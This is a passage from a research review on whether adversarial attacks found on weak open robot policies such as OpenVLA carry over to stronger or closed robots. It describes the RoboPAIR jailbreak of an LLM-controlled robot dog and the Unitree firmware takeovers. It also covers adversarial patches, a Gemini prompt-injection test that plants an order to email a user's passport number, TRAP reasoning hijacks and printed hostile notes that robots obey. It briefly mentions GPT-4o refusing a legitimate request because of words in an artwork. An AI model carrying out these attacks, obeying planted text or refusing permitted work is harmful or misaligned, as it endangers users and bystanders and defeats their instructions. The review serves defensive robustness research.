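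For the VLAs, however, outsiders cannot check how many attacks Google's red team tried, how many succeeded, or whether any used patches optimised with the model's own gradients. They also cannot check whether the test scenes resembled the training data, which can make a policy look more robust than it is. Google could answer some of these questions without releasing any weights. It could also run the missing transfer tests more easily than anyone else, because it has the closed model and other researchers have published code for attacking open ones.

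### A jailbroken robot dog

The first well-known jailbreak of a commercial robot targeted a language model rather than a VLA. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran et al., 2025) introduced RoboPAIR and tested it on three systems, including the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. In the version tested, GPT-3.5 interpreted the user's commands. The researchers could send requests and observe the responses but had no access to the model's weights. They got the robot to carry out harmful tasks, and report success rates that often reached 100 per cent across the three systems.

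RoboPAIR was less successful against ER 1.6, with success rates ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. Newer safety training may be one reason, but the studies differ too much to measure progress. The Go2 was a complete robot with an older language model, whereas ER 1.6 only had to approve or reject a request about a photograph.

Experiments on OpenVLA would have been little help in predicting the Go2 result, because the weakness was in a general-purpose language model that turned speech into commands for the robot. Researchers had been breaking the safeguards of such models for some time, so chatbot jailbreaks were a better guide. For a commercial robot with a language-model interface, the right open stand-in may therefore be an open chatbot connected to a simulated robot instead of a VLA.

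### The Unitree takeovers

Other attacks on Unitree's robots bypassed the models. On 20 September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth system that connects several Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* credits Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre with discovering the flaw, known as UniPwn. It let an attacker take complete control of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The researchers warned that an infected robot could automatically take over others within Bluetooth range.

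The next year, Olivier Laflamme showed that someone within Bluetooth range could take over a G1 EDU without pairing with it, by combining flaws in the robot's firmware with one in Unitree's cloud service. The service gave any logged-in customer a robot's secret key without checking who owned the robot. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that Laflamme worked on the robot for about three months. Laflamme also found another way to take control of the robot, over a local network. That flaw was in how the software around the robot's chatbot handled files, not in the behaviour of the language model.

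Unitree fixed the cloud service before the flaw became public. Laflamme had discovered in May 2026 that the ownership check was missing, and by his timeline Unitree added it between 1 July and 6 August. He published his findings on 27 August. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates the Bluetooth flaw as high severity in *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) and lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. Laflamme praised Unitree's response, and the company paid him a bounty, which Paganini puts at $5,000 and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) at $6,700.

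It is less certain whether the firmware has been fixed. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any version fixed the flaws (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). In December, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that version 1.5.5.0, which Unitree had released on 1 September, is said to block the attack. Laflamme had not checked the fix himself.

Some accounts of the attack claim more than the evidence supports. Paganini describes an attack on any G1 within Bluetooth range, but the official record covers the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model. The Hacker News found no confirmation that the flaws affect Unitree's other robots. Laflamme tested the spread between two robots in one room, and he says the fix to the cloud service stops that particular demonstration from working.

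### Why no policy could have predicted the firmware flaws

OpenVLA's weights contain no Bluetooth software or customer accounts, so researchers could not have found the missing ownership check by attacking them or any other open policy. A G1 EDU with the affected firmware would have been equally exposed whether it ran OpenVLA, a closed VLA or no learned policy, and a more robust VLA would not have prevented the takeover.

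According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), Unitree derived the firmware of all its models from one codebase, so a single flaw affected two robot dogs and two humanoids. The same attack worked on all four despite their different bodies and ways of moving because they shared code, much as an adversarial patch can work on two policies derived from the same model. Another robot from the same maker, possibly a cheaper one, is therefore a useful proxy for studying a robot's firmware.

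Such flaws are common enough to matter when judging a robot's overall risk. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a database of publicly disclosed flaws that the Robotic Hacking Community launched on 2 December 2026. Of its 255 robot-specific records, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127. A database of disclosed flaws overrepresents the products that researchers choose to examine, so these figures do not give the share of robots at risk. They suggest, however, that many attackers would have an easier route than designing an adversarial patch.

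Attacks on models and attacks on firmware can overlap. In a talk announced by the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hacker association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao describe gaining full control of the computer on Unitree robots by injecting instructions into the robots' AI agent. Conversely, according to Laflamme, an attacker who has taken over a G1 could, among other things, replace its onboard AI models and tamper with its perception. If a robot stores its policy on the computer the attacker controls, the attacker might also copy the weights, which would allow white-box attacks on the closed model.

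### Force limits and emergency stops

An attack on a VLA ends as a command to the robot's motor controllers, which can limit the arm's speed and force. A speed limit has a large effect on injuries because impact energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, grows with the square of the speed. If a corrupted command sets an arm's speed to one metre per second and the controller caps it at a quarter of that, the energy falls to a sixteenth. A force limit stops the arm from continuing to push after contact. In both cases, a bystander may notice only a clumsy movement even though the attack fully succeeded against the model.

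Some harmful actions, like dropping the phone in water, break no such limit. Only a model that understands the scene can catch them, and such models can be slow. In Zhu and colleagues' early tests, GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds to review one proposed action. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 28 metres in that time, so stopping the robot when people approach requires a faster sensor and controller.

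An emergency stop doesn't depend on recognising what went wrong. But even a stop with its own circuit works only if someone or something triggers it in time. Cutting power to a walking humanoid may also make it fall, and the G1 weighs about 90 pounds.

Protections that run as software on the robot's main computer are weaker against an intruder. Laflamme warns that someone who took over a G1 could disable its collision detection. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes related problems in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams. One flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi send it commands, including the emergency stop, without logging in. Another let an attacker on the local network cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE's advisory listed no fix. An operator whose only stop button is in an app may be unable to stop the robot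 once the connection is cut.

Google DeepMind compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. This works best when the layers fail independently. If three such layers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous commands, one dangerous command in 1,000 gets past all of them. But if an intruder can switch off two of them through the same computer, one in ten gets through.

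A transfer test on a commercial robot should therefore record the policy's command, the command the controller passes on, and the resulting movement. If a patch made on OpenVLA changes the policy's command but the arm stays still, the attack has transferred and the controller has blocked it. The same attack might still work on another robot that uses that policy with a weaker controller.

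## Judging what weak policies show about more capable ones

Robot policies keep improving, so a researcher who has measured an attack on OpenVLA must judge whether the result will hold for a much better policy. With no adversarial patch in view, OpenVLA completes 69 to 77 per cent of LIBERO's tasks, depending on the study, and π0.5 completes 97 per cent. A weak policy here means one with a low success rate on ordinary tasks, and it can still be large. OpenVLA has more than twice as many parameters as π0.

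### The case for lasting flaws

Specially altered images fooled neural networks long before VLAs existed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) write that over a decade of research has produced no reliable defence, and that simple attacks still defeat some reinforcement learning systems that outperform people at their task. On this view, a patch that defeats OpenVLA reveals a weakness of learned perception in general.

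There is also a mathematical reason to expect some flaws to outlive a particular policy. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, study networks that predict how a scene will change when a robot acts. Some newer policies build such predictions into their choice of movement, as *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes. In a world model, an encoder $E$ compresses the camera image and a predictor $P$ works out what happens next. Suppose that small alterations to images of two different scenes, $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{x}'$, make the encoder give both the same code. Then

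$$E(\tilde{x}) = E(\tilde{x}') \;\Rightarrow\; P(E(\tilde{x}), a) = P(E(\tilde{x}'), a)$$

for every action $a$, even if the action would have different results in the two scenes. Training the predictor cannot repair this, because the predictor never receives the information that distinguishes them. The same reasoning applies to an action head behind a vision encoder. A developer who attaches a better head to an old encoder may raise the success rate and keep the flaw.

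A wrist camera or a joint sensor could supply the missing information, so the argument is weaker for robots that have several inputs. The argument also does not show that every encoder must confuse scenes this way. Rathbun and colleagues made four families of world models significantly more robust by training encoders on adversarial images.

Weak open policies also let defenders start early. Wang and colleagues could design their check on the robot arm's apparent position because they could inspect a public model's visual features. Pang and colleagues propose a shared collection of patches for each ancestor model, which every developer who builds on that model could use for testing and training. They also suggest an alarm for visual tokens that drift from their normal values, and a comparison with an independent object detector. Pang and colleagues did not test their proposed defences, but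 anyone with the open weights could do so.

### The case for temporary defects

The opposing argument is that OpenVLA fails too easily to show much about more capable policies. A lamp or a shifted camera can make it fail without any attacker, and training on more varied demonstrations fixes much of the problem. If the next generation of policies no longer has this weakness, researchers will have spent years measuring a defect that ordinary engineering would have removed, and defences tuned to the old policy may be of no use.

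Better robots will also do things that OpenVLA cannot, such as following a written notice or working alone for an hour. A policy that lacks these abilities will pass any test of whether they can be misused. Studying only weak policies could therefore lead researchers to overestimate some dangers and miss others, and they would miss more as robots improved.

### A proposed limit on skill and robustness

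If robustness always came at the expense of skill, capable policies would remain vulnerable and weak ones would be a fairer guide. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, proves an inequality that is meant to show such a trade-off:

$$I(A^{*};A_\pi) + \big[I(A_\pi;\tilde{A}_\pi) - I(A_\pi;\delta)\big] \le H(A^{*}) + I(X;\tilde{X}).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term measures capability as the information shared by the policy's action $A_\pi$ and an expert's action $A^{*}$. The bracket measures robustness as the information the normal action shares with the action under attack, $\tilde{A}_\pi$, minus the information the normal action shares with the disturbance $\delta$. On the right, $H(A^{*})$ measures how varied the expert's actions are, and $I(X;\tilde{X})$ measures how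 much the clean and attacked images have in common.

The proof first bounds capability by $H(A^{*})$, because no action can contain more information about the expert's action than the expert's action itself does. The policy computes both of its own actions from images, and computation cannot add information, so the two actions share no more information than the images do. Subtracting the last term, which is never negative, cannot raise the left side.

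However, the limit is too loose to force a choice between skill and robustness. Tai puts $H(A^{*})$ at about 26 nats (a unit of information) and the information shared by the images at about 5,000 nats for a faint disturbance. For a stronger disturbance, a version fitted to OpenVLA's encoder gives a total limit of between 86 and 142 nats. OpenVLA outputs seven numbers with 256 possible values each, which can hold at most $7\ln 256 \approx 38.8$ nats. A policy that matched the expert perfectly and never changed under attack would therefore score at most about 65 nats, well below either limit. Tai acknowledges that the general limit is loose. Whether better training can deliver both skill and robustness remains an open question.

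### Skill and lineage in the robot results

A high success rate does not by itself protect a robot policy from attacks developed on a weaker one. OpenVLA-OFT is far more capable than OpenVLA, yet it can lose nearly all its successes to a patch made for OpenVLA. However, results on a weak policy do not automatically apply to a strong one, since π0 and π0.5 are also capable and are barely affected by patches made for OpenVLA.

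These policies differ in several ways at once:

| Policy | Normal success | Ancestor model | Action output | Main source of robot training | Effect of patches from OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69–77% | Prismatic-7B | Tokens | Open X-Embodiment | Severe |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97–98% | Prismatic-7B | Continuous, single pass | As OpenVLA | Large to severe |
| UniVLA | 93–95% | Prismatic-7B | Converted from a learned representation | Videos | Large |
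| π0 | 92–94% | PaliGemma | Flow matching | Company recordings, Open X-Embodiment | Small |
| π0.5 | 97% | PaliGemma | Flow matching | Company recordings, other sources | Small |

A statistician might try to separate the causes with a regression,

$$\text{loss} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{skill} + \beta_2\,\text{ancestor} + \beta_3\,\text{head} + \text{error},$$

where "ancestor" is 1 for PaliGemma and "head" is 1 for flow matching. Both variables are then 0 for the first three policies and 1 for the last two. The data can only give the sum $\beta_2 + \beta_3$, and countless combinations of the two effects would fit equally well. A variable for Physical Intelligence's own recordings would have the same five values, so the data cannot isolate that effect either.

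Two other comparisons support the view that the flaws persist in more capable policies. The ancestor patches of Pang and colleagues cut successes by the same proportion, within noise, in UniVLA and the much less skilled OpenVLA. Although π0 and π0.5 resisted borrowed patches, Tae and Lee could defeat both policies almost completely when they had the weights.

Neither comparison shows what better training would do. The first involves only two policies. The second uses an attack designed for flow matching, so it provides little evidence about whether OpenVLA's own weaknesses remain in π0.5. The policies that resist transferred patches may do so because they are better trained, because they are unrelated to the surrogate, or because of their action heads.

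### One lineage at several skill levels

An experiment could separate these explanations by holding the ancestor and the action head constant while skill varies. A laboratory might start from PaliGemma, attach one flow-matching head and train policies that normally complete 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent of the same set of tasks. It should reach these levels in two ways, first by training longer on the same demonstrations and then, in a separate set of policies, by adding demonstrations with new layouts and lighting. Longer training can improve a policy by letting it memorise its scenes, so comparing the two sets would show whether skill or variety makes the difference. Three training runs at each level would show how much the results vary by chance.

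Each policy would then run under six conditions: no patch, a noise patch, and four patches optimised separately on the policy itself, the weakest policy, the strongest policy and PaliGemma. The patch optimised on the policy itself tests directly for a weakness, and the other three test whether a proxy would have revealed it.

The researchers must also avoid mistaking a lack of skill for a lack of robustness. Howe and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model handled the example correctly beforehand. For a robot, the comparable measure is $D$, the share of successes with noise that the optimised patch removes. Even $D$ can be misleading, because a strong policy also completes difficult tasks that a slight disturbance might ruin. The laboratory should report $D$ separately for tasks that even the weakest policy usually completes.

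| Direct attack as skill rises | Patch from the weakest policy as skill rises | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Equally damaging | Equally damaging | The weak policy is a good proxy within this lineage |
| Equally damaging | Less damaging | The weakness lasts, but old patches no longer exploit it |
| Less damaging | Less damaging | Training reduces the weakness |
| More damaging | Either | Skill brings new vulnerability |

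If the third pattern appeared only on the route with varied demonstrations, variety would be the more likely source of protection. The design needs 24 policies, and 400 rollouts of each policy in each condition would total 57,600. At an assumed 30 seconds per simulated rollout, these would take 480 hours on one graphics card, not counting training. Pooling the three runs at each level would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on the difference between two success rates near 50 per cent, before allowing for variation between the runs.

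The laboratory should also record how many optimisation steps each direct attack needs. A skilled policy that fails only after ten times as many steps as a weaker one is more robust, even if their final scores are the same. Repeating the series with a token-based head would then separate the effect of the head from that of the ancestor.

### Model size and robustness outside robotics

Researchers have run closer versions of this experiment on language models, although they varied model size instead of skill. Howe and colleagues tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They fine-tuned the models for classification tasks, such as recognising spam, then used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to add ten optimised tokens to each text.

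Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. Size also had no consistent effect among the Qwen2.5 models, except on a test of harmful requests, where larger models resisted better. The versions used in that test had received safety training, and the researchers think the larger models learned more from it.

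Training on attacked examples had a more reliable effect. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attack's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained at every model size tested, though less against larger models.

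The protection did not always extend to new attacks. After training against adversarial tokens at the end of a text, larger models resisted tokens inserted slightly earlier fairly well, but no model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. A robot policy trained against patches in one corner of the table might likewise be vulnerable to patches elsewhere. A developer can easily test this.

These experiments varied the models' size but hardly varied their skill, because the smallest and largest Pythia models were 98 and 99 per cent accurate at classifying spam when not under attack. Robot policies, however, have often gained skill without growing. The same method suits robot policies well, but the size of the effect measured in these text models does not apply to them. A text attack can also succeed by causing a single wrong answer, whereas a robot receives new images and may recover.

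Vision models more closely resemble the part of a VLA that a patch attacks. According to the review by Howe and colleagues, they become more robust with more unlabelled training data and with deeper or wider networks, though two later studies in the review conclude that scale alone is not a full solution. These findings give some reason to expect future encoders to resist patches better, particularly if developers train them on attacked images. A complete policy may respond differently, because its projector, action head and extra cameras can strengthen or weaken an attack.

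### Three attacks on successive Gemini models

Google has also compared successive general-purpose models under attack. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it planted an instruction meant to make the model email a user's passport number to an attacker. Google optimised the instruction by three automated methods and tested the best version from each on 500 new conversations.

Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that make the attack more likely to work. Actor Critic rewrites the instruction to make it more persuasive. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) searches for creative wording, such as role-play, using only the model's written answers. The table gives their success rates.

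| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% |

TAP's success rate was 16.2 points higher on Gemini 2.0 Flash than on its predecessor, although the other two attacks became less effective. Google attributes the rise to the newer model's greater capability, which gives creative language more to exploit. That is plausible, but the models also differed in other ways. The rise probably isn't measurement noise, because *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives separate figures for Gemini 2.0 in what appears to be the same scenario, and they differ from those above by at most 7.6 points.

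Gemini 2.5 became more robust after deliberate training on attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* reports that earlier models had become more capable in general without a similar gain in robustness, and that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

The same work shows how an older model can mislead as a proxy. Planted instructions optimised on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92 per cent of the time on that model but only 18 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5. Google then ran the TAP attack directly on Gemini 2.5, and it succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time in a scenario involving calendar entries. A team that tried only the old instructions would have thought the new model much safer than it was. The two tests used different prompts, however, so the gap between 18 and 94.6 per cent does not measure the error precisely.

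These findings bear most directly on robot planners, because Google builds its planner on a Gemini Flash model and a planner can encounter hostile text. They are weaker evidence about VLAs, because a patch of meaningless pixels doesn't work by persuasion and a policy that only outputs movements can't take actions such as sending an email. With VLAs too, though, researchers need to optimise a fresh attack against the newer system before drawing conclusions about its security.

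### Steering a policy's written reasoning

Some newer VLAs produce an intermediate result before they move, such as a written subtask, a box around the target or a sketched path. Developers add this step to help policies handle new scenes and to let people see what a robot is about to do. The step also gives an attacker something new to control. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a patch to replace the robot's intended target without changing the user's instruction.

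Researchers first checked how much the reasoning matters by giving policies the reasoning for one task and the instruction for another. GraspVLA, which marks the target with a box, completed the task in the reasoning 94.2 per cent of the time and never completed the task in the instruction. With MolmoAct, which draws a path, neither the reasoning nor the instruction clearly prevailed.

The attack then optimises a patch to produce a chosen line of reasoning $r^{*}$ and the matching action. Leaving out two terms that disguise the patch, the loss is

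$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\log P\big(r^{*}_{t}\mid r^{*}_{<t},\,\tilde{O},\,I\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}},$$

where $\tilde{O}$ is the patched image, $I$ the user's instruction and $t$ counts the tokens of the reasoning. Lowering the first term makes the attacker's reasoning more probable, and lowering the second brings the movement closer to the attacker's choice. The table shows how often each robot completed the attacker's task in simulation.

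| Policy | Form of reasoning | Noise patch | Action term only | Reasoning term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct | Path and depth | 1.0% | 9.7% | 49.5% | 48.1% |
| InstructVLA | Written subtasks | 3.4% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 33.7% |
| GraspVLA | Box and grasp pose | 0.3% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 75.8% |
| Mean | | 1.6% | 5.5% | 40.9% | 52.5% |

The low figures for noise show that these robots would not often have picked the wrong object anyway. InstructVLA is an exception to the general pattern. When the attack used only the reasoning term, it wrote the attacker's subtask but then repeated meaningless movements, so corrupted reasoning does not always produce the matching action.

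Printed patches also worked on a physical robot running GraspVLA. The user asked for a carrot and the attacker wanted a knife. With a patch flat on the table, the attack corrupted at least one reasoning step in 13 of 15 trials, and the robot completed the attacker's task in 5. With the patch used as a tablecloth under the objects, the robot completed the attacker's task in 19 of 50 trials, or 17 of 50 when the pattern resembled an ordinary picture.

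MolmoAct shows that a policy can have this weakness without being very skilled. It normally completed only about half its tasks, yet it completed the attacker's tasks nearly as often. The vulnerability comes from the reasoning step that drives the robot's actions. Skill does limit what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker can't make a robot pick up a knife if it lacks the skill to do so.

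OpenVLA can't show this weakness because it goes directly from the image and instruction to movement tokens. Testing the public π0.5 weights would not help either, since they leave out the subtask stage. A researcher interested in Google's reasoning VLA would do better to start with an open policy that also reasons, but the patches are unlikely to transfer easily. Even between two versions of MolmoAct, the attack's success rate fell from 48 to 18 per cent.

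Written reasoning also allows a new defence, in which a second program compares the reasoning with the user's instruction. Huang and colleagues' lightweight checks rejected 87 to 93 per cent of attacks, depending on the policy, but also 13 to 23 per cent of normal runs, which would be a serious nuisance in daily use. The team did not test patches optimised to pass the checks.

### Obeying text in the scene

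A written sign can mislead a robot only if the robot can read. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) studied models planning a simple sorting job in which fruit belongs in a blue basket. They printed 20 hostile notes, some written to look like safety notices or system updates, and photographed each beside the baskets. A harmless note reading "Have a nice day!" served as the control.

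In almost every successful attack, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had read it and complied. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o were more vulnerable when the user gave a fuller instruction. The notes misled Gemini in 21.3 per cent of trials when the user named only the destination, and in 41.2 per cent when the user spelled out the whole sorting rule. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 19.2 to 31.8 per cent.

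*QuISE* (2026) concludes that the meaning of misleading text, more than its appearance, is the main driver of these attacks. It compared changes to the text's wording with changes to its appearance, such as blur or a new font, on 600 pairs of images and questions. Other work links the weakness to the ability to read. *Dyslexify* (2025) protects the vision model CLIP from misleading text by disabling between 5.6 and 10.1 per cent of its attention heads (small processing units), but this lowers CLIP's accuracy at recognising words by between 8 and 30 percentage points.

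Developers can't simply remove a robot's ability to read text, because robots need to heed real notices. In a physical trial in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), GPT-4o planned the movements of a small robot arm. It ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint on a toy, and in another scene it refused a legitimate request because an artwork contained the words "stop look around". Samarakoon and colleagues blocked every attack by masking all text in the image, but masking would also hide the wet-paint warning.

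Octo is a poor choice for studying such attacks because its developers did not build it on a vision-language model that had learned to connect pictures with words. OpenVLA and π0 were built on such models and may have kept some ability to read, but none of these studies tests it. Even if they can read a sign, they may not treat it as a command, because their developers trained them to act on the typed instruction.

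When a sign fails to mislead a weak policy, the policy may have rejected the message or may have been unable to read it. A researcher can separate these cases by putting the same words in the typed instruction and, if the policy can answer questions, asking it to read the sign. If it understands neither the typed words nor the sign, the failed attack is no evidence of security.

### Longer autonomous tasks

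Small errors are more likely to cause failure in longer tasks. If a disturbance ruins each step of a task with probability $p$ and the robot cannot recover, the chance of failure over $n$ steps is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 2 per cent, the chance of failure is 18 per cent over 10 steps and 64 per cent over 50. A planner that detects mistakes and retries lowers $p$, unless the attack has also misled the planner.

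Even π0.5, the policy that seemed hardest to disturb, may be more vulnerable on longer tasks. In Pang and colleagues' tests, patches made on OpenVLA from LIBERO images reduced π0.5's successes, relative to noise, by 3 to 5 per cent on the three suites of short tasks and by 20 per cent on the Long suite. Patches made from real-world images also did the most damage on the Long suite. The average over all four suites obscures this difference, though the evidence is suggestive at best because the tasks differ in more than length.

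Keeping control of a robot is harder for an attacker than disrupting it. If a patch keeps control at each step with probability 0.9, it keeps control through 10 steps only 35 per cent of the time. This may partly explain why the physical attack in *TRAP* corrupted the reasoning in most trials but fully diverted attention from the carrot to the knife in only a third.

Weak policies reveal little about long tasks because they rarely finish them. OpenVLA also chooses each movement from the current image alone, so false information from a minute earlier cannot influence it unless the effects are still visible. A robot that keeps notes or a plan could continue to act on that information. Huang and colleagues tested only simple picking and placing because open reasoning VLAs still struggle with long tasks unless they are trained for the specific task.

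An attacker might also slow a robot down. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long. OpenVLA always produces seven tokens per movement, so it has no reasoning to prolong. But a robot that reasons before acting could react late to a person, even if it eventually reached the right answer.

### How long each kind of finding should last

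| Kind of finding | Example | How well it should last |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Noise patches, complete rollouts, fresh attacks on each new model | Well, even after policies change completely |
| Mechanisms | A shared encoder passes a flaw to several policies | As long as new policies keep the component |
| Particular attacks | UADA, which works through OpenVLA's action bins | Until the design changes or developers train against it |
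| Success percentages | OpenVLA's failure rate under a given patch | Only for the tested version and conditions |

Test methods stay useful longest because their value doesn't depend on the results from weak policies. A noise patch is as useful a control for a capable robot as for a weak one. The methods do need additions as robots gain abilities. A test built for OpenVLA, for example, doesn't check whether a robot's written reasoning matches the instruction.

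A mechanism applies to newer policies only as long as its cause is still present. The theorem of Rathbun and colleagues will apply to any future policy that relies on an encoder with the flaw they describe, but a developer can replace or retrain that encoder. Researchers should therefore check for the cause before applying a mechanism to a newer policy.

Specific attacks lose effectiveness faster, as Google found when it tried old attack instructions for Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5. They are still useful as a minimum test, since a new policy that fails against a published adversarial patch clearly has a problem. Passing doesn't show that the policy can resist other attacks.

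Percentages are the least durable results, and they can differ even when the model and benchmark seem to be the same. Tai reports a normal success rate of about 95 per cent for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, while Pang and colleagues measured 79.4 per cent. That gap of about 16 points is roughly as large as the effect of Pang and colleagues' attack on OpenVLA beyond that of noise.
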